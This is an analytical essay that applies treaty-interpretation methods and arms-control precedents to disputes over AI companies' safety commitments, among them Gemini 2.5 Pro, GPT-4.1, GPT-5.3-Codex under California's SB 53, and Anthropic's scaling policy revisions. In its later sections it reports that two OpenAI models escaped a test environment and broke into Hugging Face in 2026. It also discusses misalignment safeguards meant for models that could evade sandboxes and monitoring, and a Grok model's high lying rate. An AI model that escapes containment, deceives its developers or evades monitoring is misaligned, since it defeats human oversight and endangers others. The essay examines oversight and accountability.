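The minimum can understate what was agreed, since negotiators may agree privately on things that neither side wants to publish. It can also overstate the agreement if a word such as *chengren* hides a disagreement. But a critic who starts from the minimum won't accuse one side of breaking a promise that only the other side announced.

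The same steps apply when a government institute and an AI company each announce a testing agreement. Suppose the institute's press release says the company is "providing access to its models before release", while the company's blog post says it is "collaborating on evaluations of frontier models". The shared minimum is cooperation on evaluations. If the company then launches a model that the institute hasn't seen, a journalist can report the mismatch between the two announcements and ask the company whether it accepts the institute's wording.

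## What vague wording required

Once both sides accept that a text exists, they often argue about what its words mean. A company accused of breaking its promise may reply that a preview isn't a "deployment", or that the model was never a frontier model. International lawyers have a standard method for telling fair replies from excuses thought up afterwards.

### The order of interpretation

The method is in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments adopted in 1969. It covers written agreements between states, so it applies to a company's promise only by analogy. A reader takes these in turn:

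1. **Ordinary meaning.** Read the words in good faith, as people normally use them.
2. **Context.** Read them with the rest of the text, including any preamble and annexes, and with related documents the parties accepted at the time.
3. **Purpose.** Prefer the meaning that serves what the text was for. Purpose helps to choose between meanings the words can bear, but it can't add a promise that isn't there.
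4. **Later agreement and practice.** These count if they show that the parties agree on what the words mean. One party's later explanation of its own words doesn't show that.
5. **Preparatory record.** Drafts, minutes and the circumstances of the deal can confirm a meaning. They can determine it only if the earlier steps leave the text ambiguous or produce an absurd result.

Lawyers weigh the first four together, as parts of one rule, and keep the fifth in reserve.

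Article 31 also allows a word to have a special meaning if the parties intended one, but whoever claims they did has to prove it. In the Greenland case of 1933, Norway argued that "Greenland" in older treaties meant only the colonised west coast. The court put the burden of proof on Norway, which failed to meet it.

Some generic terms, such as "frontier", also change their meaning over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that "commerce", in an 1858 treaty about a river between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, included carrying tourists. It reasoned that governments that put a generic term in a long-lasting treaty normally expect its meaning to develop.

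### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If a phrase is still doubtful after all this, the contract rule of reading it against the drafter pulls one way, and the International Court of Justice's restrictive reading of states' declarations pulls the other. (The court doesn't extend this to treaties. In the 2009 river case it refused to start from a narrow reading just because a clause limited a state's sovereignty.)

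The rules conflict over a company's safety framework because the company is both the drafter and the party making the promise. Suppose a developer writes that it will test "major" models, and nobody can tell whether a particular model is major. Under the contract rule, which resolves doubt against the drafter, the developer has to test it, but under the restrictive rule, which resolves doubt in favor of the party making the promise, it doesn't.

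Always reading vague wording in a company's favor gives the company a reason to write vaguely, but always reading it against the company gives it a reason to write nothing. The contract rule, which reads ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it, seems fairer for a policy that a company wrote alone and used to win trust. It fits the Seoul commitments less well, because two governments published them and outsiders don't know who drafted which phrase. In either case, a critic whose finding of a breach depends on the contract rule should report a breach "on one reading" and give the other reading too.

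### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short model card 22 days later and a fuller account of its safety tests on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments.

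AGORA's copy of the May 2024 text has four passages that bear on the dispute.

| Passage | What companies undertook | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| List of best practices | To "publicly report" what a model or system can do, its limitations, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate | No date |
| Paragraph I | To assess risks, "including before deploying that model or system" | No duty to publish the assessment |
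| Paragraph VII | To "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above" | Not where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" |
| Paragraph VIII | To explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess risks | A company may involve nobody, provided it explains this |

TIME's article on the letter paraphrased the pledge as one to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, and to explain whether government institutes took part in testing. The paraphrase is close, but it merges two passages. The original applies "publicly report" to a model's capabilities, limitations and proper uses. It covers risk assessments in paragraph VII, which makes exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. A reader of the paraphrase would think Google had promised to publish its risk assessments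 without exception.

The exceptions don't obviously excuse Google, though. It published the fuller account within five weeks, so it evidently didn't think the contents were too dangerous or sensitive to release. To rely on paragraph VII, it would have to explain why the contents were sensitive in March but not in late April.

Google's actual explanation came from Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini. She told TechCrunch in early April that the model was experimental, that a model card would follow when it became generally available, and that Google had already run safety tests. But "deploying" a model ordinarily means putting it into use, and by then Google had opened this one to all users of its free app. The Seoul text doesn't exempt previews or experiments. Paragraph I is about risks from "foreseeable use and misuse", which don't depend on a product's label. If Google thought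 that "deploying" had a special meaning, it had to show that the other participants understood it the same way.

Google had to assess the model's risks before 25 March, and it says that it did. It is much less clear whether Google also had to publish something by then, because neither the best-practice passage nor paragraph VII gives a date. The best argument for an early date comes from the White House commitments of 2023, which Google had also accepted, although they set no deadline either. They use the same words about capabilities, limitations and appropriate use, and add that users should understand the systems they interact with. A report published weeks after millions of people have started using a model does little to serve that purpose.

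The fairest finding is that Google published its model card late, given the purpose of the pledge, but did not miss any deadline stated in the text. Whether failing a pledge's purpose is itself a breach is a separate question. Adding "no later than the day of public release, including previews" to the Seoul text would have prevented most of the argument.

The dispute about UK AISI is also about timing. Google's spokesperson told TIME that its models undergo safety checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. TIME established that the institute received the model only after its release. Google's statement can be literally true because it gives no date for the checks, but Google was responding to a complaint about safety testing and release, and many readers would have understood that the checks came before release.

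However, Google had not promised at Seoul to give the institute early access. Under paragraph I, companies "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. The signatory was Google, an American company, so its home government was the US government, even though its DeepMind laboratory is in London. The lawmakers had a better point about paragraph VIII. Google's April document mentioned external testers without naming them, so readers couldn't tell from it whether any government had taken part.

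### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. The following month Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence.

The Seoul definition covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 solved about 55 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. It did better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 but worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both scored above 60 percent. These scores support OpenAI's position that the definition didn't cover GPT-4.1. However, the definition doesn't specify whether a model must match the leaders overall or only in some respect, and GPT-4.1, like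 Gemini, could handle unusually long documents. But if any single respect were enough, many ordinary models would count.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. If unreleased models count, a company can usually point to a better one of its own. GPT-4.1 should be compared with models that were available when it was released.

The 2023 White House commitments lead to a different answer on one reading. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 was clearly covered, because it was much better than GPT-4. If it means the time of each release, GPT-4.1 wasn't covered. The time-of-release reading fits the word "frontier" better and matches the court's approach in the river case,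 though the July 2023 reading fits the list of named models. OpenAI's position is reasonable under either the Seoul or the 2023 text, but only the Seoul text supports it without much argument.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Examples include "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases. So a model isn't exempt merely because it isn't a frontier model. This version is dated 15 April, a day after GPT-4.1's release, so a critic can't simply apply it to that release. In it, OpenAI also promises public information about "major deployments" but doesn't define "major".

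Other developers have also disputed what their commitments cover. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases followed by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. In one, Google had committed to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations.

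An increase from 31 to 85 percent is material by any ordinary meaning of the word, so Google's first answer was poor. Its second answer may be a complete defence, because the quoted words are about running evaluations, not publishing them.

xAI had less room for argument. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI's justification was that the model was for coding, so the threshold didn't apply. As Gallagher describes the threshold, it had no exception for coding models. xAI was free to write one in August, and a reader shouldn't supply it afterwards.

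### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute is the processing power that AI developers buy or rent, and it is usually a research team's scarcest resource.

The words "secured to date" make this promise much smaller than the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that many people remember. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, counting everything it owned or had under contract. The table compares a fixed share of those 100 units with a fifth of whatever OpenAI used each year. All the figures are invented.

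| Year | Total compute used | A fifth of each year's total | A fifth of the original 100 units, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 400 | 80 | 5 |
| Total | 750 | 150 | 20 |

On these figures, the popular reading would give the work seven and a half times as much compute as the literal one. By the fourth year, the literal reading would give it just over 1 percent of OpenAI's compute. The literal reading is right because OpenAI chose the phrase "to date", which has no other obvious function. The rule that doubts are resolved against the drafter doesn't help the critics because there is little doubt about the meaning.

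The phrase "over the next four years" could mean equal yearly amounts, or a little at first and most of it at the end. Fortune reported in May 2024 that people at OpenAI had been unsure which schedule the company meant.

By then the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that month, and OpenAI had moved the team's work into other research groups. About half a dozen anonymous people told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". He spoke under his own name and had direct knowledge, although he was leaving after a disagreement.

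If the promise meant equal yearly amounts, this is good evidence that OpenAI was breaking it. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the end, it still had three years to deliver when the team closed. It had also dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to a particular team, so in principle other groups could have used it. But OpenAI closed the team, announced no replacement budget and published no figures, so outsiders had little reason to assume that it would catch up later. The accusation that OpenAI failed to deliver what it had led the team to expect is well supported, but the claim that it owed the team a fifth of all its compute is wrong.

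### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a dispute over a developer's safety framework affected only the developer's reputation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the law requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The Legislature left enforcement to the state's attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

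OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out a safeguard that this rating required.

The clause is in a table with columns for capability thresholds, the risks they create and safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires, among other things, safeguards "against misalignment" that meet the framework's High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. The safeguard column contains no further condition. But in the risk column, OpenAI describes models that could get around its sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability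 to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The critics read the wording as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High once OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI says the model must also have long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It gave its own reading as the "intended meaning" and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

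OpenAI's best argument is based on the layout of the table. The last column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The only risk there that misalignment safeguards would address is the one that arises in conjunction with autonomy. On this view, a model that lacks autonomy doesn't pose the risk those safeguards are meant to address.

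Other parts of the document support the critics' reading. A second table, on less developed risks, already covers long-range autonomy. If a model has that ability and a High rating in any category, OpenAI must produce a misalignment safeguards report. OpenAI's reading would make the separate requirement for cybersecurity almost redundant. On the critics' reading, both requirements have an effect, since cybersecurity is the only one of the three main categories where a High rating carries its own requirement for misalignment safeguards.

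The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI still needs a safeguards report when a model lacks this capability, and that it should argue the point in that report.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post written by an outsider before the dispute over the clause, summarised the High cybersecurity rule as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This is useful evidence of how a careful reader with nothing at stake understood the wording, though the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's position.

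The critics have the better reading. OpenAI's later note does little to change this, because it is OpenAI's own explanation of its wording, issued with the product that raised the problem, and no one else agreed to it. An email or draft from April 2025 showing that OpenAI meant the framework to include the autonomy condition would be much stronger evidence. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so he had an interest in a strict reading, just as OpenAI had an interest in a loose one.

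#### What the two readings imply about the release

The clause is about internal use, so the public release did not itself trigger it. If OpenAI broke its framework, it did so when its own staff began using the model on a large scale, possibly before 5 February. OpenAI didn't define "large-scale", but it wrote that its monitoring system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests a good deal of use.

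If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI nearly admitted that it hadn't met the requirement. It wrote in the system card that its monitoring happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The case therefore depends almost entirely on which reading is right.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It told Fortune that proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for the ability. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence that the model had done so.

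The same system card reports that CAISI, which had early access, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. This makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it doesn't prove the model had it. OpenAI's definition requires enough independence to carry out something like a whole cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary.

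#### What California has done

The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No authority has publicly found that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53.

If the state did bring a case, OpenAI's reading could matter even if the court disagreed with it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators amended the bill before passing it to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and to exempt false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would help OpenAI if it wrongly but reasonably said that it had complied. As the analysis describes it, the exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

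California acted after a more serious event. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirmed a formal investigation of the incident and a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of obstructing investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

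The suit alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint is also one side's case, and no court has yet ruled on it. It would be wrong to cite it as official confirmation of what the Midas Project alleged in February.

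The July attack revived the argument about autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, wrote that the models had reportedly worked independently for days. If so, they would need misalignment safeguards under OpenAI's own reading of the clause. But these were newer models, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

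Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must "halt further development". A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading covered the July models, but conceded that the exploits might not satisfy "all severity levels". That phrase applies only to the first criterion. The second depends on what counts as "novel" and "hardened", and OpenAI would need to explain why breaking into another company's systems over several days didn't qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

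Taken alone, the table's wording may also suggest a shorter halt than the framework as a whole requires. In the table, the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which would let development resume once the standards were written down. But OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the framework that Critical systems require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, so in context the company has to put the safeguards in place as well as describe them.

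### Dates for the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is easier to verify than most pledges because it has a public text, unlike the government's framework for reviewing models. Three days after the signing, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were beginning to adopt this "self-regulatory safety framework".

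If a company promises an outside audit, "audit" ordinarily means that somebody independent checks records or conduct against a standard, so the company couldn't keep the promise by asking a friendly consultant for general advice. But the word alone doesn't settle which models the auditor examines, how much access it gets, what standard it applies or who sees the result. If the promise gives no date, the usual approach is to allow a reasonable time, and people can differ by many months over what is reasonable.

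On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of this. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

| Undertaking | Date added in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety teams | 31 December 2026 | How large or independent they must be |
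| Outside auditors | 31 December 2026, for hiring them | When they must finish, and whether anyone publishes their findings |
| Internal controls | 31 January 2027, for minimum standards | When each company must meet the standards |

In the Vienna Convention's terms, these dates are a later agreement about how to apply the accord, and they are good evidence of what it requires if all six companies accepted them. So far, the evidence that they did is the White House's announcement. A short confirmation from each company would settle the question, and any company that disagrees has a good reason to say so before 31 December.

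The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts work in early January could check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules meet the common minimum. A company could therefore meet the December deadline and truthfully announce that it had an external auditor before anyone had agreed on what the auditor should check.

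## Breaking the letter and breaking the spirit

A company that hired an auditor before anyone had settled what to audit would keep the letter of its commitment but do little for its spirit. People also sometimes break a rule's exact words without much harming its purpose. Critics tend to call both "breaking a promise", but the two charges need different evidence.

In 1785, the English clergyman and philosopher William Paley discussed a promise the conqueror Timur made to the garrison of Sebastia that no blood would be shed if it surrendered. The soldiers surrendered, and Timur buried them alive. Paley held that a promise binds the speaker to what he believed, when he made it, that the listener understood it to mean. He rejected using the speaker's private meaning, which would have excused Timur. He also rejected using whatever the listener understood, because a listener could then impose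 duties the speaker never meant to accept.

### A procedure in five steps

1. **Fix the text.** Find the wording in force on the date of the conduct, including any definitions both sides accepted. Keep anything only one side said in a separate pile.
2. **Establish the purpose from evidence of the time.** Use preambles, drafts, explanations given when the promise was made, and what each side was visibly worried about. A purpose that someone first mentions during the quarrel doesn't count.
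3. **Ask whether the conduct falls under the words.** If it does, the promisor broke the letter, whatever its motives.
4. **Ask whether the conduct defeats the purpose.** It has to deprive the other side of the main thing the promise was meant to secure. Falling short of what the other side hoped for isn't enough.
5. **Ask whether the promisor knew how the other side understood the promise.** Also ask how it responded. A promisor that openly rejected an interpretation is in a much better position than one that let others rely on it.

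The third and fourth questions can have different answers, so an observer should report both. The answer to the fifth mostly affects how much blame is fair, but it can also rule out a charge of breaking the spirit, as in the following case.

### The SS-19 and a definition Moscow refused

In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. They also agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation said it considered a missile heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service. It added that it regretted the Soviet delegation had not been willing to accept a common definition.

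The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was about 50 percent larger than the SS-11 it replaced. It was clearly heavy under the American definition, and many Americans accused the Soviets of cheating.

The text doesn't support them, because the definition was a unilateral statement. A heading in *1972 SALT I* (1972) distinguishes such statements from agreed statements and common understandings. The two governments did agree on other numbers. For example, neither would enlarge the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent.

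The charge that the Soviets broke the spirit of the agreement is a little stronger. Moscow knew that Washington wanted to stop the Soviet missile force from carrying ever larger payloads, and the SS-19 made the problem worse. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a Heritage Foundation review critical of Soviet conduct, warned that "legalistic defenses" can be self-defeating if they ignore the political context of the negotiations. But that context also weakens the charge. The Americans signed knowing that Moscow had refused the limit they wanted, so they can't use the agreement's purpose to add that limit afterward.

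The Soviet delegation also made a unilateral statement, about what the Soviet Union could do if America's NATO allies acquired more modern submarines (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The United States didn't consider itself bound by it. Anyone who thinks the American statement bound the Soviet Union has to explain why the Soviet statement didn't bind the United States.

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union finally agreed on a definition of a heavy missile in the SALT II treaty, which the United States never ratified. The treaty classed any missile larger than the SS-19 as heavy, which made the SS-19 the largest light missile.

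### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, restricted defences against missiles. Both sides feared that a country able to shield its whole territory might be tempted to strike first. Large radars could guide such a shield and took years to build, so the treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards.

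In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, that faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

Soviet officials knew that the Siberian radar broke the ABM Treaty. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna pointed inwards. He also wrote that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about monitoring space. *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, another Soviet paper published by the university, objected to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. The objection may have been fair, but an American breach wouldn't make the Siberian radar legal.

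The American accusation was more credible because it was joined by people who were not looking for an excuse to abandon arms control. Arms Control Wonk (2019) lists Gerard Smith, Robert McNamara and George Kennan among those who publicly criticised the Kremlin. Smith had led the American team that negotiated the treaty.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told James Baker that the radar station was for early warning and that its location was chosen for convenience and to save money. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

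The Soviet Union broke the letter of the treaty, and its own minister said so. It's less clear whether it broke the spirit. If Shevardnadze was telling the truth, the radar wasn't part of a secret national defence, which the rule existed to prevent. Mikhail Gorbachev had even offered to let international staff run it. But satellites couldn't show the Americans what the Soviets intended, and the rule about location meant they didn't have to guess. In 1988 the American delegation to a review of the treaty called the radar a "significant violation of a central element", as the Federation of American Scientists (1988) records. That seems right, since a country that breaks a simple, visible rule to save money takes away the other side's main reason for confidence.

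Most disputes about the treaty were less clear. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) notes that most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years concerned "gray" areas. The two governments dealt with several of these by negotiating further agreed statements, including one about what counted as testing "in ABM mode". Negotiating a clarification is better than trading accusations of bad faith, though it requires both sides to want an answer.

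### Reagan's broad reading and Nunn's reply

In 1985 the Americans wanted more freedom under the ABM Treaty. President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences that might include lasers in space. But in Article V of the treaty, each side had undertaken "not to develop, test, or deploy" space-based ABM systems.

The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that this ban covered only the technology of 1972. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and a laser is none of these. A separate agreed statement covered systems based on "other physical principles" and called for discussions about limiting them. On this broad reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space as long as it didn't deploy them.

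The narrow reading depends on the word "currently". Listing what a system currently consists of implies that it may later consist of something else. On this reading, lasers that shoot down missiles are also ABM systems, and Article V bans testing them in space. The agreed statement then closes a gap by restricting new technology at the fixed, land-based sites where the treaty allowed some defences.

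Taken alone, those phrases allow either reading, but the purpose favours the narrow one. If either side could perfect a space-based shield through testing, the other would have to assume that deployment might follow within months, and would build more missiles in the meantime.

Sofaer's best argument was that the Soviets had never agreed during the negotiations to American proposals to ban testing and development of such systems. If that was true, the argument that clears the Soviet Union over the SS-19 would also clear the United States here, because neither country could hold the other to a limit it had itself refused.

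In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, replied after studying the classified negotiating record, what officials had told the Senate in 1972, and both governments' later conduct, and concluded that the administration was wrong on all three. Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* reports that Sofaer conceded his review of the Senate record had been "incomplete", and that Nunn conceded there were "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record. Sofaer's concession matters more. The ambiguities leave the question open, but officials had described the treaty to senators in the narrow sense before they voted, which is good evidence of how the American side understood its own promise.

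One senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Sofaer's and Nunn's use of the negotiating record had "resolved nothing" and set a dangerous precedent. His frustration is understandable, because the record consisted of years of secret notes in which a determined lawyer on either side could find a helpful passage.

The new, broad reading of the treaty appeared when the old one had become inconvenient. Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported the broad reading, said that some experiments had been so successful that it was becoming essential to work out what the treaty permitted. That motive is a reason to ask why nobody relied on the broad reading earlier, though it doesn't make the reading wrong.

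According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, Nunn also warned that he would oppose Reagan's next arms treaty unless the administration backed down. The administration kept insisting that the broad reading was legally correct but limited its tests to what the narrow one allowed, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The United States therefore never carried out the tests that would have broken the treaty on Nunn's reading. In 2002 it left the treaty, using a clause that allowed withdrawal on six months' notice.

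### Iran's missiles and the "spirit" of the nuclear deal

In Resolution 1929 of June 2010, the United Nations Security Council decided that Iran "shall not undertake any activity" related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. This was a binding order rather than a promise Iran had made.

Iran and six world powers reached a nuclear deal in July 2015. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which replaced the earlier resolution when the deal took effect in January 2016. Under the new text, Iran was "called upon" for up to eight years not to undertake activity related to missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering nuclear weapons. Both changes weakened the text, because "called upon" normally expresses a request and "designed to be" let Iran argue about what its engineers had intended. The deal itself, which contains Iran's own undertakings, does not limit missiles.

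The date of a test therefore matters. A UN panel found that Iran's launch of a medium-range missile in October 2015 violated Resolution 1929, which was still in force. When Iran tested more missiles in March 2016, the American, British, French and German governments called the tests "inconsistent with" Resolution 2231 rather than a "violation" of it, presumably because the new resolution only called on Iran to refrain from activity that the old one had prohibited.

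In 2017 President Trump said Iran was violating the spirit of the nuclear deal, and his administration pointed to Iran's missile tests, among other things. International inspectors were reporting at the time that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. To support its claim, the administration cited a line in the deal's preface in which the parties anticipated that carrying out the deal would contribute to regional and international peace and security.

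The charge fails at the second step. Both sides said the agreement's purpose was to ensure that Iran's nuclear programme would be exclusively peaceful, and missile tests didn't give Iran a bomb or conceal one. The hope for regional peace in the preface is so broad that almost any hostile act could count as a breach. The negotiators had also argued about missiles and settled on a softer sentence in a separate document, so Iran could reasonably think it had kept its freedom to test. As with the SS-19, the accuser was invoking the spirit of the agreement to get a restriction it hadn't obtained in the text.

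The accusation has some merit. A missile that made sense only with a nuclear warhead would have been evidence that Iran still wanted one, and so relevant to the deal's real purpose. Showing this would have required analyzing particular missiles. Critics could also argue, without claiming that Iran had broken a promise, that the tests were dangerous or that the deal was bad because it left missiles out.

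### How ordinary people judge these cases

Psychologists have tested whether people care more about the words of a rule or its purpose, and the answer depends on what they ask.

In *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (2014), Garcia, Chen and Gordon asked participants to judge culpability in stories that separated breaking a law's literal terms (its letter) from violating its perceived intention (its spirit). Participants judged someone more culpable for violating both than for breaking only the letter. They also found people culpable for violating the spirit without technically breaking the law. The effect appeared in several legal settings.

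Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), asked instead whether someone had broken the rule. The title refers to a question legal philosophers have debated since the 1950s, whether a rule against vehicles in a park forbids an ambulance or a war memorial made from a working truck. The researchers compared cases that matched only a rule's text with cases that matched only its purpose. Text and purpose both influenced people's answers, but text had more influence. People relied more on purpose when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, and more on text when the conditions encouraged analysis.

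*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended the work to 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across its studies. Participants preferred the text overall, though the strength of that preference varied markedly between countries. Legal experts relied on the text more than laypeople did, because they were better at ignoring whether they approved of the act. In another experiment, participants who had an incentive to match a partner's answers without communicating kept closer to the literal meaning, probably because it was the easiest thing for two strangers to agree on.

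These results are compatible, because people can think that someone kept a rule and still blame them for defeating its purpose. The experiments are about laws and rules, which an authority imposes, so they apply only roughly to promises. But they suggest that someone who reads "the company broke its commitment" will probably imagine that it did something the text forbade. A critic who has evidence only that the company broke the spirit of its commitment should say so in the headline as well as in the body of the article.

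### Rewriting a promise before it binds

Both categories cover cases where a company's conduct changes while the text of its commitment stays the same. An AI company can also change the text and continue as before. If it promises to pause when its models reach some level of danger, and deletes the promise shortly before they do, it can avoid pausing without breaking the letter of any version.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most complete example, partly because the company has been unusually open about its revisions. Its policy page lists earlier versions and includes marked-up comparisons for recent ones, so outsiders can check each change.

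Anthropic (2023) called the original policy a "public commitment to a concrete framework". The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

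The table shows some of the changes since then and when the old wording would have mattered. Most of the changes are taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic changed | When the old wording would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now prompts more tests, not automatic safeguards | Already in force |
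| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below | ASL-3 safeguards began in May 2025, when tests for ASL-4 would have been due |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | The same month |
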